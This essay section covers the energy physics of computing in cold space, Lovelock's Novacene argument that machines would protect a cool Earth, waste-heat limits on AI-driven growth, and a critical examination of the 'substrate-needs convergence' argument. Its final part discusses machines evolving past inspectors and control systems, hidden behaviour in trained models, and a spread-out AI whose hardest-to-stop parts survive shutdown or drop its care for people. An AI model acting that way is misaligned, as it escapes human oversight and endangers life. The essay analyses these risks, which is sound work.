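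Batteries are harder to run in the cold. Charging a standard lithium-ion battery below 0 °C can coat one of its electrodes with metallic lithium, which permanently damages the battery. The liquid that carries charge through the battery freezes well above −100 °C. A cold computer would need to keep its battery warm, as Mars rovers do, or store energy in some other way.

The hardware best suited to extreme cold uses superconductors, materials that carry a steady current with no resistance. Most superconducting logic is made of niobium, which superconducts only below about 9 K, and engineers usually run it at around 4 K. Its switches are Josephson junctions, two pieces of superconductor with a very thin barrier between them. Switching one takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 500 times less than the best ordinary gate in Ho and colleagues' range. The circuits need shielding from stray magnetic fields,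 and the junctions are large. The biggest chips have had roughly a million of them, compared with 208 billion transistors in a B200.

On Earth, superconducting logic also needs a refrigerator, and a machine in a warm place can't get around the Landauer limit by cooling itself. Erasing a bit at 3 K releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules of heat. Even a perfect refrigerator uses 99 times that much energy to move the heat into a room at 300 K, which brings the total to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, exactly the limit at 300 K. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, by Ćirković and Bradbury, likewise counts the energy used for cooling as part of the energy each step requires.

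A cooled computer can still use less energy than today's chips, even counting its refrigerator, because today's chips are so far above the limit. A real refrigerator might use 400 joules to remove one joule at 4 K, which would cancel most of the 500-fold advantage. But a team at Yokohama National University has built a superconducting adder with adiabatic switches that release only about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction. With refrigeration included, that is still well over a hundred times less than the best ordinary gate releases.

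A computer in deep space would not need a refrigerator, but it would still need a radiator. At 4 K, a square metre of radiator emits only about 11 millionths of a watt more than it absorbs from the sky, so a computer that produced one watt of heat would need nearly 90,000 square metres of radiator.

### Cold and dark places

Ćirković and Bradbury looked for the best places in the Galaxy to compute. An object between the stars absorbs starlight, so it is warmer than the background radiation. Starlight weakens towards the edge of the Galaxy, so Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to move outwards as they process more information. But there is less matter to build with at the edge, and the dark gas clouds closer in, which can be as cold as 10 K, form and break up within about a million years.

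Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, has made a similar suggestion about "quintelligence", his word for artificial intelligence based on quantum computing. According to Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), he thinks it would work best in cold, dark places and would be small. Light travels just over an inch during one step of a 10-gigahertz computer, so parts that must share up-to-date information at that speed have to be close together. A civilisation of such machines might stay in interstellar space and want to be left alone.

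Quantum computers benefit from cold because stray heat disturbs the delicate states that hold their information. But many current designs need to be much colder than space. Superconducting quantum processors run at about 0.02 K, so deep space, at about 3 K, would be too warm for them. They would still need a refrigerator there, but the minimum energy needed to remove a joule of heat at 0.02 K would be about 100 times lower than in a warm room. Other kinds of quantum hardware work at higher temperatures, and a better design might not need a refrigerator.

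Wilczek's two preferences also conflict. A cube an inch wide at 3 K can lose only about six billionths of a watt to the sky. At the Landauer limit, that would allow 2 × 10¹⁴ bit erasures a second, so a small, cold thinker is possible in principle. With the best of today's ordinary gates, the same heat would allow about 60 million switches a second, which a large processor performs in far less than a microsecond. Until hardware comes much closer to the limit, a small, fast computer has to be warm or have a large radiator.

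The best temperature therefore depends on the machine's goals. A machine with a fixed store of fuel and no deadline can do more computation per joule by running cold and slow, provided its hardware is efficient enough to benefit and lasts long enough. A machine with rivals or a deadline does better with a plentiful energy supply and a radiator as hot as its chips can tolerate. Solar power also favours running warm, because the machine can't save sunlight for later by leaving it uncollected.

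## Lovelock's Novacene and the Earth's temperature

Machines that stayed on Earth would not have the cold of deep space to work in, but the planet's temperature might still matter to them. In *Novacene* (2019), the British chemist and inventor James Lovelock argued that it would matter enough for them to protect the living world. If he was right, a superintelligence would depend on much the same environment as people do, which would make people safer.

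Lovelock calls his machines "cyborgs", meaning self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials, with no flesh. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a Nautilus excerpt from the book, he predicts that they will become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He does not expect a war between cyborgs and humans, because "initially at least" the cyborgs will need humans and the rest of the organic world to keep the Earth cool.

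The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Lovelock argues that living things have so far kept the Earth from overheating. He thinks machines cannot stand much more heat than people can, so they will want a cool planet and will keep the living world because it cools the Earth.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. The hypothesis is that the Earth's living things, air, oceans and rocks form one system that regulates itself. Lovelock estimates that the Sun's output has risen by 20 per cent in 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the surface to about 50 °C. He thinks life prevented this, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Chalk cliffs, for example, are made of the shells of tiny sea creatures, which contain some of that carbon.

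Critics asked how organisms could regulate a planet without planning to. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with black and white daisies and a star that slowly brightens. Black daisies absorb sunlight, so they do well while the planet is cool, and they warm it. As it gets hotter, white daisies take over and cool it by reflecting sunlight. The temperature stays fairly steady over a wide range of starlight without any planning by the daisies, which only grow or die.

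Watson later doubted how much this shows about the real Earth. Meehan Crist, reviewing *Novacene* for the London Review of Books, reports Watson's alternative explanation that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed stable, so any observers will find a stable past whether or not life caused it. Scientists now accept that living things strongly affect the climate, and Lovelock's argument about machines depends on little more than that.

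Daisyworld also points to a weakness in the argument. The model's temperature stays near what suits daisies because daisies grow badly when it is too hot or too cold. Machines that worked equally well at 10 °C and 40 °C would provide no such feedback between those temperatures. Lovelock seems to have recognized this. According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, he expected that self-regulation would eventually stop serving "our form of biosphere alone".

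### A cool planet or a cool building

Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports Lovelock's view that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50 °C. Lovelock had tested the limit for people in the 1940s, when he and a colleague burned their own skin with a copper rod. The rod took a minute to cause a burn at 50 °C and one second at 60 °C. But that experiment was on living cells, and most processors run at full speed until they are close to 100 °C.

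The machine needs somewhere to put its heat, but the planet can be hot as long as the machine's enclosure is kept cool. Keeping a data hall at 27 °C when the air outside is at 47 °C takes at least 0.07 units of electricity for each unit of heat removed, and perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 with real equipment. That is expensive but feasible, and data centres in the Gulf already operate on summer afternoons about that hot.

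A warmer planet would still make machines harder to cool. A dry cooler removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between its coolant and the air. With coolant at 45 °C and air at 35 °C, the difference is 10 °C. If the air warmed by 6 °C, the difference would fall to 4 °C, and the operator would need a cooler two and a half times as large to remove the same heat. Chips that can run with hotter coolant would avoid most of this increase. So machines have a reason to prefer a cool Earth, but they could survive warming in this range by spending more on cooling.

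Lovelock's better argument concerns what happens to the planet. The Earth's average surface temperature is now about 15 °C, and Lovelock, in *Gaia’s Fever*, another excerpt from the book, gives these limits:

| Temperature | What Lovelock expects |
|---|---|
| Sea surface above 15 °C | Nutrients stop rising from below, and the surface water loses most of its life |
| Global average of 30 °C | Possibly a tipping point that speeds up further warming |
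| Sea surface of about 40 °C | Water vapour traps so much heat that warming runs away |
| Global average of 47 °C | An irreversible slide towards a planet like Venus |

The last of these would be bad for machines too, since a server on Venus would need more electricity for cooling than for computing. Lovelock's figure of 47 °C is also reasonable. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the temperature at which an Earth-like planet starts losing its water to space at about 57 °C, give or take 10 °C, so 47 °C is at the bottom of that range. Lovelock confusingly uses 47 °C both for a hot day in Baghdad and for the average of the whole planet. He also thinks it very unlikely that the whole surface will get that hot in the imaginable future.

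People and machines therefore share an interest in keeping the Earth from becoming like Venus. But people would be in serious trouble long before the Earth came near that point, and machines might not be.

### Cooling without living things

Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who helped Lovelock finish the book, gives a reason for thinking that silicon could not keep the Earth cool alone. On a hot day, a slate roof is far hotter than a conifer next to it, because the tree cools itself by evaporating water. But the tree is a poor guide to the planet, because evaporation only moves heat from the leaf into the air, and the Earth still has to radiate that heat into space. Life affects the Earth's temperature much more through its control over carbon dioxide.

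Lovelock accepts that machines could also cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, he says his cyborgs might put up mirrors and that such projects would be well within their capability.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. Cutting this by 3.3 watts, or 1.4 per cent, would cool the planet by about 1 °C, ignoring feedbacks. To do this, a sunshade in space would need an area of roughly 1.8 million square kilometres, about the size of Libya. Mirrors on the ground would work less well because of clouds, haze and night. If each square metre sent an extra 100 watts back to space on average, they would have to cover 17 million square kilometres, the area of Russia. Reflective particles high in the atmosphere would be much easier. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the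 world by about half a degree for a year or two, and living things played no part in this.

Reflectors, though, need upkeep, and if they failed, the warming they had held back would return within years. Forests and plankton repair and replace themselves using sunlight and common materials, which no machine can yet do. Early machines with few factories would be foolish to wreck this natural cooling system before they had another. This is a good argument for Lovelock's view in the period he means by "initially at least", but it gets weaker as the machines get better at building things.

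Lovelock's argument also gives the cyborgs a stronger reason to preserve plankton than to preserve people. Crist points out that it is not at all clear that humans are needed to control the climate. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that humans contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism, but his cyborgs would be more intelligent than humans, and at present people are mainly warming the planet.

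### How long the alliance would last

If the machines could leave, they would have less reason to look after the Earth. Lovelock thought that nowhere else in the Solar System would suit them better, whereas Moravec and Rees expected them to prefer space. Lovelock gives little argument for his view beyond the harsh conditions on Mars, which are a problem mostly for people.

Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for UnHerd, asks why machines that powerful would keep the Earth in any recognisable form. He suggests they could remove the warm atmosphere or turn the planet into processors. Lifting the atmosphere out of the Earth's gravity would take about 3 × 10²⁶ joules, which is half a million years of human energy use at the present rate, and the oceans would then start to boil and replace it with steam. A sunshade would take far less energy. But Chivers is right that Lovelock never explains why very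 capable machines would have to use the living world to control the temperature.

Lovelock himself did not expect them to use it forever. According to Powell, he thought they might eventually replace plants with electronic light collectors, after which oxygen levels would plummet and "organic Gaia will probably die". (Oxygen would actually fall slowly. If photosynthesis stopped, the decay of all living matter and all the carbon in the soil would use up less than 1 per cent of it. People would starve long before they suffocated.)

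How long this would take is unclear. Powell reports that the age of cyborgs could last about a billion years, while Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, says Lovelock expected it to last about a century. In another interview, *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Powell asked whether cyborgs could survive the Sun's brightening. Lovelock replied that beings who think 10,000 times faster than people might not worry about something that seemed so far away. The Sun brightens by only about 1 per cent in 100 million years, and if cyborgs would not worry about that, it can hardly be their reason for keeping peace with people.

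### How much heat would warm the planet

Lovelock's machines cool the Earth, but a large enough machine industry would heat it. Nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat, and the planet, like a satellite's radiator, has to be warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam derive a simple formula for small amounts of warming:

ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S)

ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the present average temperature (288 K) and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. For a warming of 1 K, Q has to be 0.7 × 1,360 ÷ 288, or about 3.3 watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth, that is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts.

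Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy production at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts. Warming the Earth by 1 K would take about 85 times that power. This is some 30,000 times the average power of the world's data centres in 2025, a level they would reach after about 15 doublings.

The real threshold is lower because of climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and, by the usual central estimate, eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C. That is 1.3 watts per square metre for each degree, so 33 times present energy use would be enough for 1 K of warming. Feedbacks remove only one or two of the 15 doublings in energy use between today's data centres and the threshold.

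Balbi and Lingam's paper also contains evidence of this. They checked their formula against climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave a warming of 0.36 K, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

### Power from sunlight

These figures apply to energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, as in fossil and nuclear fuels. Solar power is different. The ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway, so a solar panel warms the planet only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers.

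The figures in the table are for a panel assumed to reflect 10 per cent of the sunlight and turn 22 per cent into electricity. They don't include the atmosphere's effect on the reflected light.

| What the panel covers | Sunlight reflected before | Extra heat per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 6% | −0.2 |
| Grassland | 20% | 0.5 |
| Bright desert | 40% | 1.4 |

A nuclear power station releases about 3 units of heat per unit of electricity, including the electricity itself, which becomes heat when it is used. Solar power on the ground therefore adds less heat in every case, but Svedic's deserts are the worst place for it. Satellites that beamed solar power to Earth would lose this advantage, because they would bring in energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

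Solar power on the ground is also limited by the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, they would absorb all of that sunlight, and the Earth would be about 27 K warmer in Balbi and Lingam's model, before accounting for feedbacks.

### Growth rates and times

Humanity's waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the extra greenhouse gases. Waste heat matters only if energy use keeps growing. Balbi and Lingam, who study how long technological civilisations last on any planet, take three levels of warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6 K might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At 12 K, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42 K, the planet starts to lose its oceans.

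The next table gives the energy use needed to reach each level, as a multiple of today's. The column with feedbacks uses the 1.3 watts per degree given above, which is only a rough guide to large warmings. The last entry in that column is based on more detailed climate models, which generally find that the Earth would begin to lose its water if sunlight became 10 to 20 per cent stronger.

| Warming | Energy use, no feedbacks | Energy use, with feedbacks | Years at 2% growth, with feedbacks |
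|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 85 times | 33 times | 180 |
| 6 K | 520 times | 200 times | 270 |
| 12 K | 1,080 times | 400 times | 300 |
| Loss of the oceans | 4,400 times | 600–1,200 times | 320–360 |

Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even at 1 per cent a year, a planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth in its energy use. It would be hard to avoid this by making machines more efficient. If they produced a tenth as much waste heat, 2 per cent annual growth would bring the heat back to its original level in 116 years.

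Nachtrieb and Smith apply similar arithmetic to AI, which they suggest could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year. By their formula, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 310 years at 3 per cent growth and 62 years at 15 per cent. The algebra is fine, but the result isn't a forecast. They start from all human energy use, but by their own figures AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and nobody has shown that total energy use could grow by 15 per cent a year for six decades. Growth would also have to continue while the planet became unlivable. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has an interest in the paper's conclusion that growth will have to move into space.

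### Two papers on AI's heat

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a paper from March, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main limit on AI in the coming decades will be the Earth's capacity to absorb and shed heat. They write the total as

Total heat = present heat − heat saved by AI + heat from AI

and add that it must stay below a planetary limit. AI might save heat by finding better routes for ships, for example, since the computing uses far less energy than the fuel it saves. But they warn that a cheaper, more efficient economy usually grows, and that machines running the economy could expand until their own heat exceeded what they had saved.

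That is a real possibility, but the paper doesn't show how close it is, because it gives no value for the planetary limit. Its other numbers are illustrations rather than measurements. It supposes that a joule of computing saves ten joules elsewhere, that AI's heat overtakes its savings when machines manage, "say", three times as much production as people do now, and that the heat exceeds the planetary limit at ten times.

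Some of the physics is also doubtful. The Earth radiates more heat as it warms, at least until it gets close to losing its oceans, but Zhu and Zhu describe this outlet as already working near its maximum. They also call solar power thermally safe, which is roughly true on dark ground but not in a bright desert. Most importantly, the world's data centres produced about 0.0001 watts of heat per square metre in 2025, which is 25,000 times less than the warming effect of the extra greenhouse gases. If their power use doubled every five years, their heat would take about 75 years to warm the planet by 1 K. Grid connections, chips and permits are much more pressing limits. In the meantime, AI affects the climate mostly through how its electricity is generated, because the carbon dioxide from burning coal or gas traps more heat within months than the burning released.

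In an April sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) calculate that the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it has warmed by 1.5 °C since pre-industrial times. It is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so they calculate that it will reach that point in 6.5 years. However, almost all of the gain is due to greenhouse gases, and they admit that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". All human energy use equals only 3 per cent of the gain. At their 2025 rate, data centres would take about 80,000 years to release 1.42 × 10²³ joules.

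The sequel also suggests that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the 6.5 years to four or five. If AI did this through its waste heat, its heat output over those years would have to average 10 to 20 times all present human energy use. The paper doesn't explain how anyone could build that much computing so quickly.

### A ceiling above the human limit

Waste heat becomes a serious issue if machines can build more machines without human workers. Davidson and Hadshar's 100 trillion robots, at 100 watts each, would use 10¹⁶ watts. If that power came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 6 K before feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam fear that biodiversity would collapse at that level of warming. If the power used by data centres doubled every year from its 2025 level, the waste heat would be enough for 1 K of warming in about 15 years rather than 75.

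Heat limits industry on Earth, including for a superintelligence, but the limit depends on what the industry's owner wants to protect. People would want to stop well below 33 times present energy use, especially since greenhouse gases would add to the warming. Machines that only needed to avoid losing the oceans could go to 600 times present use or more, provided their coolers still worked in the hotter air. A sunshade would let them use even more energy and would protect people too, but it would also reduce the supply of solar power.

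Balbi and Lingam expect any surviving civilisation to either stop increasing its energy use or move its energy-hungry industry into space. Machines could do either, but they would not need to do so while the temperature still suited people. With feedbacks, energy use would have to double only four or five times to go from causing 1 K of warming to causing the loss of the oceans. The oceans take years to decades to warm up, so an industry that doubled its energy use every year could go through most of those doublings before the full warming showed up in measured temperatures.

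## Substrate-needs convergence, the argument that machines would make the Earth unfit for life

Lovelock expected machines to protect the living world because they would need a cool planet. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a research programme called AI Safety Camp, also start from what hardware needs but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that self-sufficient machines would slowly change the Earth to suit their hardware until nothing else could live on it, even if the machines began with goals that people liked. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material that a machine or an organism is made of.

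Svedic found it reassuring that computers and people need different surroundings. If Landry and Ellen are right, that difference is the danger.

### The argument in six steps

Ellen set out the argument in *The Control Problem* (2023). With Ellen's help, Will Petillo divided it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without taking a position on whether it is true. Six steps are enough to follow it:

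1. Hardware wears out, so machines that last must keep making new parts, which takes particular conditions.
2. Those conditions differ from the ones organisms need, and some are deadly to them.
3. Self-sufficient machinery keeps changing as it learns new code and replaces or rearranges its parts.
4. Changes that help parts to last or multiply become more common, whatever the designers intended.
5. No control system inside the machinery can detect and correct all the effects its parts have on the world.
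6. The surroundings therefore drift towards what the hardware needs, and life dies out.

Landry and Ellen's argument is about machinery that can make all its own parts, so it doesn't yet apply to any AI. David Krueger's *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026) describes AI as "en route to artificial life" and cites Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to one another. But those agents run on computers that people build, power and replace.

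In the comments on Petillo's post, Landry expects the harm within "the next few hundred years or so". Ellen reports Landry's estimate as less than 500 years. Both think machines would evolve much faster than organisms because factories can replace hardware in days or months and code can spread between machines almost instantly. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the series that includes Petillo's post, concludes that the only safe course is not to build such machines.

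Many researchers worry that an AI would gather resources on purpose, because energy and materials help with almost any goal. An AI with the goal of calculating more digits of pi, for example, might take over power stations. Landry and Ellen's argument does not assume that an AI has such a plan or a hostile goal.

Suppose a company has a thousand cleaning robots. Half recharge when their batteries fall to 10 per cent, and the other half at 30 per cent. Those that wait until 10 per cent sometimes run flat on a staircase and end up as scrap. If the company copies the software of surviving robots into new ones, most of its robots will eventually recharge at 30 per cent and take up the charging points more often, even though nobody chose that outcome and no robot had it as a goal.

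Petillo's example from nature is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that can make rats lose their fear of cats, the animals it breeds in. Rats are far cleverer than the parasite, but that doesn't protect them.

### Factory conditions and the open air

Hardware and organisms need different conditions mainly during the hardware's manufacture. A working server runs well in office air, apart from some corrosion by oxygen and moisture, but making its chips involves molten silicon at over 1,400 °C and gases that are deadly to breathe. Petillo bases the second step of the argument on this difference. A reply in the discussion of *Designing for Perpetual Control* adds that people would have to stay away from the machines' refineries and cleanrooms.

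People already work a few metres from these processes, because the molten silicon is in a sealed furnace and the gases are in pipes. The workers' white suits are mostly for keeping the chips clean. So a machine can need deadly conditions without those conditions spreading across the planet.

Creating special conditions in a building also takes far less work than creating them across a planet. A hall of 100,000 cubic metres contains about 28 tonnes of oxygen, which its owner could flush out with nitrogen. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes, as much as 40 trillion such halls. Selection would also favour changing the hall, because a factory that improved its own air would get all the benefit, while one that tried to improve the planet's air would do all the work and share the benefit with every other factory. This leaves a serious gap between the argument's second step and its last.

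But industry's effects reach far beyond its buildings. Chipmakers etch circuits with gases such as carbon tetrafluoride. They destroy most of the leftover gas, but some escapes. Carbon tetrafluoride stays in the air for about 50,000 years and, over a century, traps roughly 7,000 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Mines are even harder to enclose. In 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026), an essay from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, also raises the concern that uncontrolled AIs could pollute on an unprecedented scale.

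Machines would also need land. Powering all the world's data centres in 2025 with solar panels that produce 45 watts per square metre would take about 1,200 square kilometres of panels. If that area doubled 17 times, the panels would cover all the land on Earth. Forests and farms would be gone by then, even if the air still suited them. People have mostly displaced other species by ploughing and building on their habitats, without needing conditions that would kill those species.

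Waste and land use make the argument more plausible, but they change it. Life would die out because the machines took its space and left their waste behind, whether or not conditions on Earth shifted towards what the hardware needs.

### The Great Oxidation

Organisms have changed the atmosphere for all other life before. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, release oxygen as waste. They probably did this for hundreds of millions of years while iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes reacted with nearly all of it. By about 2.4 billion years ago, more oxygen was being produced than the iron and gases could remove. Oxygen in the air rose from less than 0.001 per cent of its present level to perhaps a few per cent of it, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation.

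Most microbes of the time lived without oxygen, and it was poisonous to many of them. Ice sheets spread at about the same time, possibly because oxygen destroyed methane that had kept the planet warm. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out, because they left few fossils.

This is good evidence that organisms can change a whole planet without any plan, and that the change can stay hidden for a long time while something absorbs their waste. But it gives little support to the idea that such changes drift towards what the organisms need, because cyanobacteria did not need the oxygen and had to evolve defences against it.

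Life survived the Great Oxidation. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in the human gut, and others, including our ancestors, evolved to use it. But life had many millions of years to adapt to oxygen, and it would have a few centuries to adapt to Landry's machines.

Unlike cyanobacteria, people can measure the air and decide to stop changing it. The electronics industry, for example, used to clean circuit boards with a chlorofluorocarbon, one of a family of chemicals that seemed safe because they hardly reacted with anything. In 1974 chemists warned that these chemicals could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals. The ozone layer is now recovering.

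Petillo answers examples like this well, arguing that people protect their surroundings because they depend on them, while a machine made of other materials has no such built-in reason. A thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer and poorer crops, but it would hardly affect a server indoors. Machines would need to care about living things to have a reason to protect the ozone layer, so it matters whether their goals would last.

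### Copying without mistakes

Evolution by natural selection needs inherited variation that affects how many copies each variant leaves. Cells make mistakes copying DNA, but computers can detect nearly all copying errors. In a reply to Ellen, Tamsin Leake argued that an AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting code to suffer almost no corruption before the end of the universe.

The arithmetic supports Leake on copying. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and a damaged copy almost always gives a different number. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing. Even if machines made a trillion trillion damaged copies, the chance that any of them passed would be about 1 in 10⁵³.

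Ellen replies in *The Control Problem* that correcting errors at one level reveals little about errors at a higher one. A checksum can confirm that a program is the same as it was yesterday, but not that yesterday's program was safe. A computer virus can copy itself without error and still do harm. Ellen also cites research showing that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no practical test will find. Learning also changes a machine, so a check that rejected every change would stop it learning.

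Exact copying therefore prevents random mutations but not all variation. Selection could act on the remaining variation faster if the machines made new copies more often. Suppose one program in a million has a variant that leaves 1 per cent more copies than the others in each generation. The variant would take about 1,400 generations to spread to half the programs. That is about 7,000 years if a generation lasts five years, as for a server, but less than four years if the machines copy their software every day. Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, is right that the slowness of biological evolution is a bad guide to how fast machines could evolve.

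But inspectors could stop a variant like this without catching every copy, as long as they removed copies faster than it spread. If they removed 5 per cent of its copies in each generation, its numbers would be multiplied by 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, each time, and it would die out.

Ellen answers that inspection is itself a kind of selection. It removes the variants that inspectors can detect and leaves more room for the ones they can't, as antibiotics do with resistant bacteria. This is a real problem, and it means that the inspectors would have to keep improving, but it doesn't follow that they would lose.

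### One machine, many parts

Some critics doubt that a single AI in control of everything would evolve, since it would have no rivals. Petillo replies that even a single AI would be a population of parts, and some parts could multiply at the expense of the whole. Cancer cells do this in the body. The immune system destroys most of them early, but some survive and kill the body.

The comparison with cancer only partly supports Petillo, because it shows that larger systems aren't always harder to control. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people, yet a smaller share of elephants die of cancer. One likely reason is that they have 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one.

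Elephants have this defence only because their ancestors lived and died in large numbers, and the better-protected ones had more offspring. A single planet-wide machine could not improve that way, because there would be no others to take over if it failed. It would have to get its defences right by design, or test them on smaller systems first.

### Prediction and control

Most of the published debate is about the fifth step, the claim that no control system could be good enough. Petillo says proving it is beyond the scope of the post, and adds in a comment that the argument depends on mathematics "beyond the scope of what I understand". Landry and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, were both on the programme of Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* in June 2025, which aimed to give the subject a more formal basis.

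Petillo offers an analogy rather than a proof. When three bodies orbit one another in space, tiny errors in a forecast of their paths grow exponentially, so nobody can predict the paths far ahead. Petillo suggests that the effects of a superintelligence on the world might be similarly hard to predict.

However, engineers can control some things that they can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope has an unstable orbit, and small errors in its path nearly triple in about 23 days. It would drift away if left alone, but engineers keep it in place for years by measuring its position and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. They don't need a long forecast if they can correct errors before they get large.

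The telescope's operators know what to measure. In the 2025 post, Ellen stresses that a control system works only through its sensors, calculations and actuators, while evolution works through every physical effect the machinery has. Adding more monitors doesn't fully solve this, because monitors have side effects too. A thermostat can control a room without tracking every molecule, but somebody has to know to measure temperature. People spent decades checking whether chlorofluorocarbons were poisonous or flammable while the chemicals were damaging the ozone layer 20 kilometres up.

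Dakara, a commenter on Petillo's post, proposes to deal with such failures by using 100 layers of defence, or 10,000 if necessary, so that evolution would have to get through all of them at once. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of all 100 failing in the same year would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if a single mistaken assumption had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of disabling every layer, adding layers could not bring the annual risk below one in a thousand. The two London hospital data centres, for example, were meant to back each other up, but both failed on the same hot day.

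Landry instead relies on a mathematical claim that no program can predict, even approximately, whether an arbitrary other program has some abstract property, such as safety. This resembles Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a certain thing, such as print a 7. But an engineer only needs an answer for one program, which the theorem doesn't rule out. For example, a program that prints "1" ten times and stops will never print a 7.

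Landry replies that nobody can predict what a learning machine will learn, so it counts as the general case. This doesn't follow, because a limit can hold whatever the machine learns. A 13-amp fuse limits the current a machine can draw, however clever its software becomes. The harder problem is that the safety of all life on Earth depends on the world as well as the program, and nobody has a complete enough description of the world to prove anything about it. Yampolskiy points out that no one has published a proof that people can control highly capable AI, even in principle. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that such AI would be dangerous.

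Another comment on the post puts the dilemma into a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

In this formula, y is the AI's effect on the world, with positive numbers for good effects, and x is its capability. The exponent a is how fast its power to control itself grows, and b is how fast the number of things it has to control grows. If b is larger than a, the effect is good only when x is below 1, and the commenter thinks an AI that weak couldn't do anything important. The values in the table are invented.

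| Capability x | x² − x³ | x³ − x² | 1,000x² − x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 | About 250 |
| 10 | −900 | 900 | 99,000 |
| 2,000 | About −8 billion | About 8 billion | −4 billion |

Swapping the exponents reverses the result. In the last column, control still grows more slowly than what it has to control, but it starts with a large advantage, so the effect stays good until x reaches 1,000. The formula expresses the worry clearly, but nobody has measured the exponents or the starting advantage. Petillo and Dakara agreed at the end of their exchange that people need to investigate the relative strength of these forces.

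### Would machines restrain themselves?

A superintelligence could presumably understand the argument as well as people can. Leake thinks one with good goals would see the danger and choose another course, or shut down itself and all other AIs if nothing else worked. A commenter on Petillo's post compares such an AI to a villager who learns he is turning into a werewolf and kills himself to save the village.

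Landry objects that the story assumes a lasting concern for the village, which is the point in dispute. If a machine concluded that it could not stay safe for people, it might drop that goal and pursue its others. Another reply in the thread adds that an AI still in a laboratory can easily be switched off, but shutting down one that has spread across the world could favour whichever parts are hardest to shut down.

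Dakara suggests that the AI could help people for 20 years and then destroy itself. That would avoid most of the danger, because convergence is supposed to take centuries. Petillo answers that an AI that holds itself back could lose out to one that doesn't. This is a reasonable worry about competition between AI developers, but it is no longer an argument that control is impossible.

Machines might also have a culture of restraint. One critic gave Ellen the example of India, where most Hindus do not eat cattle although they easily could. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cattle need almost the same surroundings as people, and that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal. The point about surroundings is good, since land that supports people can support cows. The claim that restraint must be nearly universal is too strong. Laws against theft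 work even though some people steal, because others stop them.

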